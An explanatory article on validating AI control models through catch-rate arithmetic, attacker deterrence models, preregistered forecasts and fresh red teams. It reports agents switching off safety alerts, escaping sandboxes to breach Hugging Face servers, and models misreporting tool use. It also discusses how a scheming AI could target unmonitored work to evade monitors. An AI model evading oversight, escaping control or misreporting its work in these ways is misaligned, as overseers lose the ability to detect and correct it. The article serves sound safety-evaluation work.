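# Validating AI control models against fresh red teams and deployment incidents

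## What a control model predicts and what it means to validate one

An AI control model is a quantitative model that predicts how often the safeguards around an AI system would catch its attempts at sabotage, and how much harm would still occur. Developers need such predictions because they increasingly give internal work, including safety research and the training of new models, to AI agents. These agents carry out long tasks on their own and could use their access to files, code and tools to do damage. The *Risk Report* (2026) from the AI developer Anthropic defines sabotage as an AI's use of its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Its example is an AI that alters the results of safety research. According to Anthropic, the likelihood of serious harm depends partly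 on whether the AI has dangerous goals, even intermittent ones, and partly on how much monitoring and oversight it is under.

The adversary in most control models is a scheming AI, which pursues hidden goals while deliberately appearing to comply. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, points out that such an AI might hide its capabilities as well as its objectives from the people meant to align and monitor it. Good behaviour under testing would then be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so developers also want safeguards that work even if the AI is hostile.

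Monitoring is the safeguard that matters most here. An AI model called the monitor reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged transcripts, judge whether something is wrong and decide how to respond. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the monitoring that frontier developers use for their own agents as offline, because the review takes place after the agent has acted. Detecting a problem therefore does not undo what the agent has already done. Developers combine monitoring with other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside work on the model's alignment, sealed-off environments (sandboxes) and safeguards that block an action outright. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, noted that companies, outside organisations and governments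 already use AI monitors, and argued that measuring the monitors' performance could inform how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

### A worked example

Take an invented developer whose monitor sees 90% of what its AI agents do. That share is the coverage. To learn how well the monitor works, the developer stages an exercise in which a red team attacks the safeguards and a blue team runs them. Nobody has an AI that is known to be scheming, so the red team uses a stand-in: a person, an AI under instructions to attempt sabotage, or an AI with special training to do so. In the exercise the monitor flags 80% of the sabotage attempts in front of it, and the reviewers confirm 90% of the attempts it flags. The predicted catch rate is then

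0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or 64.8%, and the remaining 35.2% of attempts go uncaught.

The catch rate covers the whole process, so an attempt that the monitor flags but a reviewer dismisses counts as a miss. Developers have tended not to publish this full rate. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that testers construct to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take) but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer, although later filters can discard them. In the example, a developer that published only the 80% would leave readers to assume that it catches four attempts in five.

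Now suppose the AI makes three attempts. The probability that all three go uncaught is 0.352³, or about 4.4%, so the developer has a 95.6% chance of catching at least one.

Both products rest on independence assumptions. Multiplying the three rates is always valid if they are the share of attempts that fall within the monitor's view, the share of those that the monitor flags, and the share of flagged attempts that reviewers confirm. But the developer measured coverage over all activity, nearly all of it harmless. Using the same 90% for sabotage assumes that where an AI attempts sabotage is unrelated to what the monitor covers. If half the attempts took place in the unmonitored 10% of activity, the catch rate would fall to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%. The agent might also change the coverage. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) describes OpenAI agents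 that weakened and switched off alerts for an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, behaviour for which OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Using the reviewers' 90% similarly assumes that flagged attempts in live work are about as easy to recognise as those in the exercise.

Cubing 0.352 also assumes that the three attempts are independent and equally likely to get through. Suppose instead that all three occur in one deployment, which the monitor covers either entirely or not at all. With probability 0.1 the deployment is uncovered and every attempt gets through. With probability 0.9 it is covered, and each attempt gets through with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. The chance that all three go uncaught is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28³, or about 12%. This is nearly three times the earlier figure, even though the catch rate for any single attempt is still 64.8%.

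Such gaps do occur. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the episode began during internal cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran without its misalignment monitors. Running more agents or allowing more attempts in that environment would not have given those monitors more chances to detect misbehavior.

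### When an attacker would strike

The calculation so far takes the number of attempts as given. The attacker model, the part of a control model that describes when and how the attacker strikes, has to supply it. In the simplest version, borrowed from game theory, the AI weighs a gamble. It gains *g* if the attempt goes uncaught, loses *L* if the safeguards catch it, and gets zero if it behaves. With catch rate *c*, the expected payoff from striking is

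(1 − *c*)*g* − *cL*,

which is positive only when *c* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At the example's catch rate of 64.8%, the attacker would expect 0.352 − 4 × 0.648 = −2.24, so it does not strike. The catch rate could fall to just above 20% and this attacker would still not find sabotage worthwhile.

That comfortable margin depends entirely on two numbers that nobody can observe, the AI's gain from succeeding (*g*) and its loss from being caught (*L*). The loss might be retraining or shutdown, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway has little to lose. If *L* is only 0.25*g*, the catch rate needed to deter the AI rises to 80%, and the same safeguards no longer deter it. At a catch rate of 64.8%, the AI is deterred only if *L* is above about 0.54*g*.

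The *c* in the formula is the catch rate the AI expects when it chooses, which may differ from the true one. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a game-theoretic study of the Hugging Face incident, acknowledges that its model leaves out learning: agents that watched their peers attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk, so deterrence would fade unless detection sometimes happens and is visible to them. The AI may also be able to tell monitored work from unmonitored work. If it can, it faces a catch rate of zero in the unmonitored tenth, where the formula predicts an attack at any positive *g*. Every attempt would then fall in that tenth, so the 64.8% average would not apply to any of them. A developer cannot fit the catch rate before modelling the attacker, because the attacker's choices affect the catch rate.

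### Five separate predictions

A full control model yields several predictions, and each of them can fail without the others.

| Prediction | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of AI activity that the monitor sees at all | 90% |
| Catch rate | Share of sabotage attempts that the whole process detects and confirms | 64.8% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless activity that the monitor flags | 1% (a further assumption) |
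| Attempt rate | How often the AI tries sabotage, caught or not | Zero, if *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and the AI cannot pick out unmonitored work |
| Harm before the first catch | Damage done before the safeguards stop the AI for the first time | 0.54 uncaught attempts on average, if the AI keeps trying regardless |

Errors in the parts can cancel in the total. A developer who believed that coverage was complete and that the monitor flagged 72% of attempts would also get 1.0 × 0.72 × 0.9 = 64.8%. No test of the overall catch rate could distinguish this model from the original, yet they predict different chances that three attempts in a single deployment all go uncaught: 4.4% for this model and 12% for the original. Measuring coverage directly would distinguish them. GovAI recommends that developers publish a similar breakdown: the fraction of outputs they monitor, the fraction of synthetic attacks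 that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

Developers can lose track of coverage, even though it sounds like simple bookkeeping. When Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it missed a set of transcripts from agents that turned out to have internet access. It found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and they included an incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

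The false-alarm rate matters because reviewers have limited time. If the example's agents produce 100,000 harmless transcripts a week, the monitor reads 90,000 of them and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, flags 900. Reviewers would have to find any real attempt among those 900. Reviewers who confirmed 90% of flagged attempts in an exercise, where real attacks were common, may do worse when almost every flagged transcript is harmless. Lowering the false-alarm rate would give them less to review, but the monitor would usually miss more attacks. Diario TI describes OpenAI making the opposite choice in the first layer of its system, which it tuned to catch as much as possible, leaving later layers to sort out the false alarms.

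Predicting harm requires the number of attempts that get through before the first catch. If the attempts are independent and the AI does not stop, the average is (1 − *c*)/*c* = 0.352/0.648, or about 0.54. This understates the damage under offline monitoring, since the caught attempt can also do harm until somebody steps in. That delay varies widely. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a responder began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

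### Why a good fit is not validation

The invented developer got its 80% and 90% figures by calibration, which means it fitted the model's parameters to the results of the exercise between the red team and the blue team. If it then checks the model against the same exercise, the agreement will be excellent, but this won't test the model because its parameters were fitted to those results. Validation means comparing the fitted model's predictions with data that wasn't used in the fitting.

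Reuse of old data is harder to spot when the data influenced the design of the safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a scheming agent has a 50% chance of a successful attack before any control measures. The blue team proposes a monitor that uses a less capable, trusted model. The red team shows that this monitor often misses subtle sabotage, so the blue team replaces it with a more capable but untrusted one. This is a sensible way to build safeguards, but the first round's attacks are then useless for judging the new monitor, because the blue team chose it in response to them.

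Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 100 attacks, and the blue team reworks it until it flags 80 of the same 100. The monitor may be better in general, or the changes may help only with those 30 extra attacks. It scores 80% on the original attacks in both cases. Against a fresh red team, meaning one whose members, attacks and tasks had no influence on the model or the safeguards, a generally better monitor would still flag about 80% of attacks, while one tailored to the original attacks would fall back towards 50%.

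OpenAI's own tests include both sorts of evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, it expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity with the new system switched on. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it expanded the system, so the replay mostly shows that it closed a known gap, and Diario TI adds that no one has published an independent check. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event, but it is only one catch. Calculating a catch rate requires the total number of attempts, including those nobody noticed, and incidents don't provide that number. One way to get it is to insert artificial attack records, known as planted test cases, into live operation.

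New data can still come from the wrong population. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats its evaluations as proxies and describes how well they generalise to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. In one study, OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in production. Models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers. Still, models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production. The tests were therefore of some use for ranking models, but the rates, which a control model needs, did not carry over unchanged. In the example, an error of ten percentage points in the monitor's flag rate moves the catch rate by about eight points.

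### Point predictions, bounds and conditional claims

Whether a test result counts against the model depends on how the developer intends the 64.8% figure. If it is a point prediction, the developer is claiming that the catch rate on new data will be about 64.8%, allowing for chance. A large test with a catch rate of 85% would then count against the model, as would one with a rate of 45%. If the figure is only the basis for an upper bound on risk, the developer is claiming that at most 35.2% of attempts get through, and a catch rate of 85% is consistent with that claim.

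Bounds suit safety arguments because they let the developer err on the side of caution. The developer can give the red team advantages that a real attacker might lack. In the hypothetical case from 2024, for example, the red team may prompt and fine-tune the agent to carry out strategies the red team designed. The developer can also choose pessimistic inputs. With coverage of 80%, a flag rate of 70% and a confirmation rate of 80%, the catch rate is 44.8%, so the developer claims only that no more than 55.2% of attempts succeed. Such a cautious claim is more likely to hold up when tested, but it is less useful for deciding whether to deploy the system. It also still assumes that the real attacker does no better than the pessimistic inputs allow, and an attacker that can find the unmonitored work might do better.

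The catch rate supports a conditional claim, that *if* the AI attempted sabotage, the safeguards would probably catch it. It does not by itself show whether the AI will try. Apollo Research separates these in its list of claims that developers should be able to make with confidence. One is that the model never attempted subversion during internal deployment, and another is that subversive reasoning would come to light. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) likewise separates a claim about coverage from the conditional claim that monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company if one occurred.

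The conditional claim is attractive because it doesn't require the developer to guess *g*, *L* or the AI's motives, though it is disputable whether anyone can test it without a scheming AI. Estimating the total risk also requires the attempt rate. Ten attempts a year at a 64.8% catch rate leave 3.5 uncaught on average, while no attempts leave none uncaught, however bad the monitor is. A developer who argues that the AI will be deterred because the catch rate exceeds *g*/(*g* + *L*) needs to be right about both the catch rate and the attacker model. The September escape at OpenAI would be evidence against a claim that the model never tries to leave its environment, and modest evidence for a claim that the monitors would notice if it did.

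## Fixing the predictions before the test

If a developer sees the results before stating exactly what its control model predicts, it can nearly always interpret them in a way that makes the model right. Suppose the safeguards catch only half of a fresh red team's attempts. The developer might say that 64.8% was a rough average, or that this red team was unusually strong, and either could be true. Preregistration removes that freedom by requiring the developer to write down its predictions and the rules for judging them, then deposit the document with a date stamp where nobody can alter it, before running the test.

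### The procedure

The developer first freezes the control model's equations and fitted parameters. It also freezes the safeguards, which means the monitor's version, instructions and flagging threshold, and the reviewers' guidance and staffing. If the blue team improves the monitor halfway through the test, the results describe a mixture of two systems, which the predictions don't cover. A developer won't always want to leave a known vulnerability open for a month. If it has to fix one during the test, it should register new predictions for the changed system and report the earlier results separately.

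Each prediction then needs a range. The exercise that supplied the parameters was only a sample of possible attacks, and the test will be another, so the range should allow for chance variation in both. It should also allow for any drift the developer expects in the agents' work.

Next come the measurement and the scoring rule. "Catch rate" is too vague to register until the developer has said who counts the attempts and how soon a reviewer must confirm one. The scoring rule turns a prediction and a result into a number, so that the developer can compare its model with a rival forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, registered forecasts of how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave and scored them with the binomial negative log-likelihood. For a predicted rate *p* and *K* catches in *N* attempts, the score per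 attempt is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. On average the true rate gets the lowest score, so a forecaster gains nothing by shading the figure up or down. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the safeguards catch 120 of 200 attempts, a forecast of 64.8% scores 0.68 and a forecast of 99% scores 1.85.

The developer also lists its auxiliary assumptions, with a check for each, and runs the checks whatever the test result. If it ran them only after a bad result, it would find flaws only in tests with bad results.

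Finally, the modeling team states before the test which result would lead to which revision of the model. Otherwise, it can respond to any failure by adjusting whichever part is easiest to change.

### A registration for the 64.8% example

Suppose the exercise behind the 64.8% figure consisted of 200 attempts within the monitor's view. The monitor flagged 160 of them (80%), and the reviewers confirmed 144 of those 160 (90%). The developer now plans 200 attempts by a fresh red team and might register the following.

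| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Frozen items | Monitor version, instructions and flagging threshold; reviewers' guidance and staffing; all fitted parameters |
| Test | 200 attempts over four weeks, placed at random across all agent activity |
| Measurement | The red team's sealed log gives the number of attempts; an attempt counts as caught if a reviewer confirms it within 48 hours |
| Scoring rule | Negative log-likelihood per attempt, compared with a baseline forecast of 50%, the catch rate under the previous monitor |
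| Upper bound on risk | At most 55.2% of attempts get through |
| Assumption: the red team is fresh | Check its members' access records and compare its attacks with the old ones |
| Assumption: reviewers cannot tell test attempts from live work | Ask reviewers afterwards to guess which were which |
| Assumption: the agents' work has not changed | Compare the mix of tasks with the mix at the time of fitting |
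| If an assumption fails its check | The result counts neither for nor against the predictions that rely on it, and the developer repeats the test |

The numerical predictions need their own table. Their ranges allow for chance variation at the 95% level, except the range for false alarms, which the developer bases on how much false alarms varied in earlier weeks.

| Prediction | Value | Range | Revision if the result is outside the range |
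|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, as a share of attempts | 90% | 86–94% | Correct the inventory of monitored work |
| Share of attempts in view that the monitor flags | 80% | 72–88% | Refit this rate, then test it on another fresh red team |
| Share of flagged attempts that reviewers confirm | 90% | 83–97% | Examine workload and guidance, then refit |
| Catch rate | 64.8% | 56–73.5% | Revise whichever rate above is out; if none is, refit all three |
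| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.8–1.2% | Recalculate the reviewers' workload |

The attempt rate is missing because this test cannot measure it. A red team attacks because it is told to, so the number of its attempts is not evidence of how often the AI itself would try.

Random placement checks the coverage figure by testing whether the monitor sees 90% of the work, but it does not test whether an attacker could find the other 10%. To test that, the developer would register a separate prediction and let the red team choose where to attack.

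The developer should decide before the test how to treat two results that could cause an argument later. The first is a catch rate that falls within its predicted range only because the parts err in opposite directions, for instance when the monitor flags 70% of attempts and reviewers confirm 98%. Under the registration, the model has then failed on two of its predictions even though the total fits. The second is a count of 112 to 115 catches, which is within the range for the catch rate, but the 50% baseline scores better than the model unless the safeguards catch at least 116. The developer could require both a result in the range and a better score than the baseline before claiming support for the model.

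### Bounds and wide ranges

The point prediction in the registration can be too high or too low, but only a low catch rate can refute the upper bound. With 200 attempts and a 5% risk of rejecting a true bound, the developer would have to reject the bound if there were fewer than 78 catches.

This makes a weak red team convenient for the developer, because clumsy attacks raise the catch rate and the bound holds in every such test. That result is informative only if the red team had a real chance of getting more than 55.2% of its attempts through, which the developer can't establish from the catch rate alone. Registering a point prediction next to the bound helps somewhat, because a catch rate of 85% would then miss the prediction and need explaining. The safeguards may be better than expected, or the red team may have been worse, and the registration should require the developer to check for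 a weaker red team before raising the predicted catch rate.

Wide ranges are a related problem. A predicted catch rate of between 0% and 100% is useless because no result could prove it wrong. A range of 30–95% is only a little better, since it covers both a system that misses seven attempts in ten and one that misses one in twenty. Whether such a range is useful depends on the decision. In the earlier deterrence example, the whole range is above the 20% threshold for an AI with much to lose, so the forecast is precise enough. For the AI with little to lose, the 80% threshold falls inside the range, so the forecast can't show whether the catch rate is high enough.

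Scoring whole forecasts instead of single rates shows how much a forecaster loses by being vague. A forecaster who considers every count from 0 to 200 catches equally likely gives each count a probability of about 0.5%. The registered range covers only 36 counts, from 112 to 147, and gives them about 2.6% each on average. A result inside the range therefore favours the narrow forecast by roughly five to one, while a result outside it favours the vague forecast.

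### OpenAI's registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues studied ordinary misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as lying about tool use, without an adversary. But their study includes most of the steps above, and they published enough detail to show where the procedure worked and where it fell short.

The researchers simulate a release before it happens. They take conversations users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet. The researchers then freeze the instructions for a grader, another AI model that labels each reply, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real replies from the new model. They simulate only one reply per conversation because adding more turns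 did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, traffic from the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern awareness of being tested and misalignment, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done.

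For GPT-5.4 they registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts rates more accurately than the assumption that each rate stays where it was with the previous model.
- It also forecasts them more accurately than "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To get rates from this set, the researchers fitted the relation between test scores and realised rates for the three earlier models.
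- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

The window for checking ran from 7 to 21 days after release and yielded roughly 700,000 conversations.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of change. In 13 cases, the realised rate for a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Only four of the 13 cases are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two. The other nine are from earlier releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts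 and the test therefore produced no prediction of direction.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is to be expected, because the categories range from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000 replies, and a category that is rare in one release usually stays rare in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

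This fits the result for the first hypothesis, which got no support. The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66, where a small value would have favoured the simulation). A few categories decided the matter:

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
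| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, since nobody could have got it from the old rate. The gain there and the loss on fabricated facts were almost equal, so the direction of the average depended on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, and the paper acknowledges that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

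Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than the previous rates did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision. However, a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change that much, and using the previous rates means forecasting no change, which is bound to look bad in the categories that did.

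The second hypothesis did better. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but the authors do not call this confirmation because they had to correct the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also found that they had registered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that had made their own method look better in the first comparison. They publish the results with and without the corrections. A developer who kept the predictions in an unpublished spreadsheet could have corrected or ignored either error without anyone knowing.

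The third hypothesis is a bound, so an audit could appear to confirm it by failing to detect misbehaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The registered assumption that addresses this weakness is that the audit finds any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would occur about 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour, which is also a registered assumption, the total risk of missing one is at most 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but only one case supports the audit's sensitivity. Run on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit would have discovered calculator hacking, which was fairly common in that model.

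### Where the error came from

A bad forecast could have two causes in this study. People might have used the new model differently from the old one, or the simulation might not have reproduced the conditions in which ChatGPT really runs. To separate them, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / realised rate = (simulated on old traffic / simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic / realised rate).

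The first ratio isolates the change in traffic, because both sides use the same model and simulated environment. The second isolates the effect of the environment, because both sides use the same model and traffic. The two effects can cancel, so the forecast looks perfect if the old traffic halves the estimate and the environment doubles it.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this. Tools are a harder problem because the result of a web search or a file command depends on the state of the world at that moment, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

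The study tested a remedy on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to coding agents. A second AI model simulated the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A third model then had to pick the real session out of a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. This part of the study is the most relevant to control models because it concerns agents working inside the company.

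Traffic was a smaller source of error, but the researchers found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. They suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have been better. Anyone who registers a catch rate also has to choose which period the agents' work comes from.

### When the forecasts became final

The researchers preregistered this study, but they completed the final forecasts more than a month after the model had gone into use. They filed the first registration on 6 March 2026. After the model's release they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and filed an amended version on 20 April. The hypotheses, categories, time window and scoring rule stayed the same. Nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcomes.

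Williams and colleagues describe the March filing as preceding the release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the window that opens seven days after release starts on 12 March, which implies that the model was released on 5 March too. The discrepancy hardly matters here, since the card itself contains early forecasts. For example, it estimates that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The amended forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the realised rate was 63.4. If the grader stayed the same, the improved simulation made this forecast less accurate.

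Amending a registration before seeing the data is defensible if the old version remains available, but also changing the measurement can make the predictions untestable. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly validate its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the realised rates. Running the old graders alongside the new ones might have preserved the comparison.

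The same card has new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. OpenAI predicted that it would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It estimated these changes by simulating both models and comparing the results, so that a constant bias in the simulation would cancel out. A developer replacing a monitor could do the same, and register the expected change in the catch rate as well as the rate itself.

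### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't access OpenAI's private traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free use of ChatGPT in return for releasing their chats. The researchers had each new model write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

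Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with realised rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in real use, so public data could reproduce at least one quirk of a particular model. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most with agents as in the rest, as might be expected when two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Public chat data is therefore of limited use to an outside group that hopes to check a control model without the developer's cooperation, because control models concern agents almost exclusively.

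### What carries over to control models

The study's simple baseline, its scoring rule chosen in advance, and its public record of amendments would all transfer well to validating control models. The baseline may be the most valuable of these. Without it, the main result would have been a correlation of 0.91, and nobody would have noticed that last year's figures predicted the outcome about as well.

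The error analysis also has a direct counterpart. In the invented exercise, the safeguards caught 72% of the attacks the monitor could see. Suppose the developer runs the fresh red team's attacks in both the exercise environment and live operation, and the safeguards catch 60% of the visible attacks in the first and 54% in the second. Twelve points of the shortfall then come from the new attacks and six from the change of environment. The new attacks call for a better monitor or a lower predicted flag rate, but the loss in live operation might come from tired reviewers, which would need a different remedy.

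The forecasts themselves don't transfer. Williams and colleagues could predict one month's misbehaviour from the previous month's conversations because the people using ChatGPT were not trying to defeat the forecast. A scheming AI would choose when to misbehave, and might never do so in the kind of work the developer sampled. Rarity is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An AI that attempts sabotage ten times a year could easily stay below that rate. The paper recommends the method as an addition to red-teaming.

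A more basic difficulty is that the study applied the same grader to the simulated and the real replies. If the grader overlooks half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast and the realised rate will both be half of what they should be, and they will still agree. This is tolerable for OpenAI's purpose as long as the grader's blind spots stay constant, but a control model has to predict how much oversight misses. The number of attempts therefore has to come from someone who knows about them independently of the oversight process, such as the red team that made them or the staff who planted the test cases.

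## Assembling a fresh red team

How well a new red team's results test the control model depends on how much its exercise has in common with the one that supplied the model's parameters. If the same people attack the same tasks with the same ideas, the developer mostly measures chance variation.

### What to hold out

A developer can hold out six things from both the fitting and the design of the safeguards, and each can expose a different error.

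| New in the test | Error in the control model that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Attackers | The fitted rates reflect the skill or habits of the first red team |
| Attack ideas | The monitor flags the kinds of attack its designers had in mind and misses others |
| Tasks | Sabotage is harder to spot in some kinds of work than in the work the exercise used |
| Environment | Live tools, logs and review queues differ from those in the exercise |
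| Attacking AI model | A more capable AI gets more attempts through |
| Time period | The agents' work or the reviewers' habits have changed since the fitting |

New attackers with similar training to the previous ones may think of similar attacks. A stricter test sorts the known attacks into families and holds out at least one whole family. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using a language model told to keep a password secret. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt in a large set would extract the password. When they fitted the forecast only to the mildest family of prompts and tested it on the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. On their logarithmic scale, a typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000.

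*Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) reports that the environment also matters. Predictions from a deployment's own tasks were off by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for predictions from a different test environment.

A new attacking model is the most relevant holdout when the developer fitted its control model with an older AI and is about to deploy a newer one, though it is disputable whether any stand-in resembles a scheming AI. The newer AI may also have new tools, which past data doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour are not evidence that such forecasts would stay accurate after sudden changes in what a model can do or access.

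If the developer changes all six things at once, a bad result shows that the control model is wrong but not where. Suppose the developer instead has a new team make 100 attempts on the old tasks and 100 on new ones, all within the monitor's view. If the monitor flags 78% of the first hundred and 60% of the second, the new tasks probably caused the drop, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points. Splitting the attempts makes each estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about nine points for each half compared with six for all 200 together.

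### Leakage

A red team is no longer fresh once it learns how earlier attacks fared. If the developer tells the team which attacks got through, it will probably repeat them, and the test will measure a weakness the developer already knew about. If the developer tells the team only which attacks failed, it will avoid those, and the catch rate will fall largely regardless of whether the original prediction was right.

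Leakage in the other direction occurs when the blue team tunes the monitor on the test attacks, even if it only lowers the flagging threshold after looking at a few misses. A partial overlap is enough to do damage. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the attacks its designers have seen and 60% of new ones. If 40% of the "fresh" attacks are really old ones, the measured flag rate is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74,

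and a monitor that is 20 points worse than the predicted 80% appears to be only six points worse.

When AI models write the attacks, a new red team can easily repeat old ones by accident. If the blue team used a model to generate practice attacks for the monitor, and the new red team gives the same model similar instructions, many of the new attacks will be near copies of the practice attacks. Of the two registered checks on freshness, only the comparison of old and new attacks would reveal this.

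Old attacks can also be too weak to test a new safeguard. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained their model and found that the highest probability of a leak on new passwords fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. But the strongest prompts in that test came from a program that had optimised them against the model before it was retrained. An attacker who optimised against the retrained model might do much better. Whenever the developer changes a safeguard, the red team needs time to attack the new version.

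Each set of attacks can serve as a test only once, so a developer with a limited budget might hold some sets back for later tests.

### Success per unit of effort

A report that a red team "found no way through" is almost meaningless unless it states how much effort the team spent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. More effort also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 answers per request.

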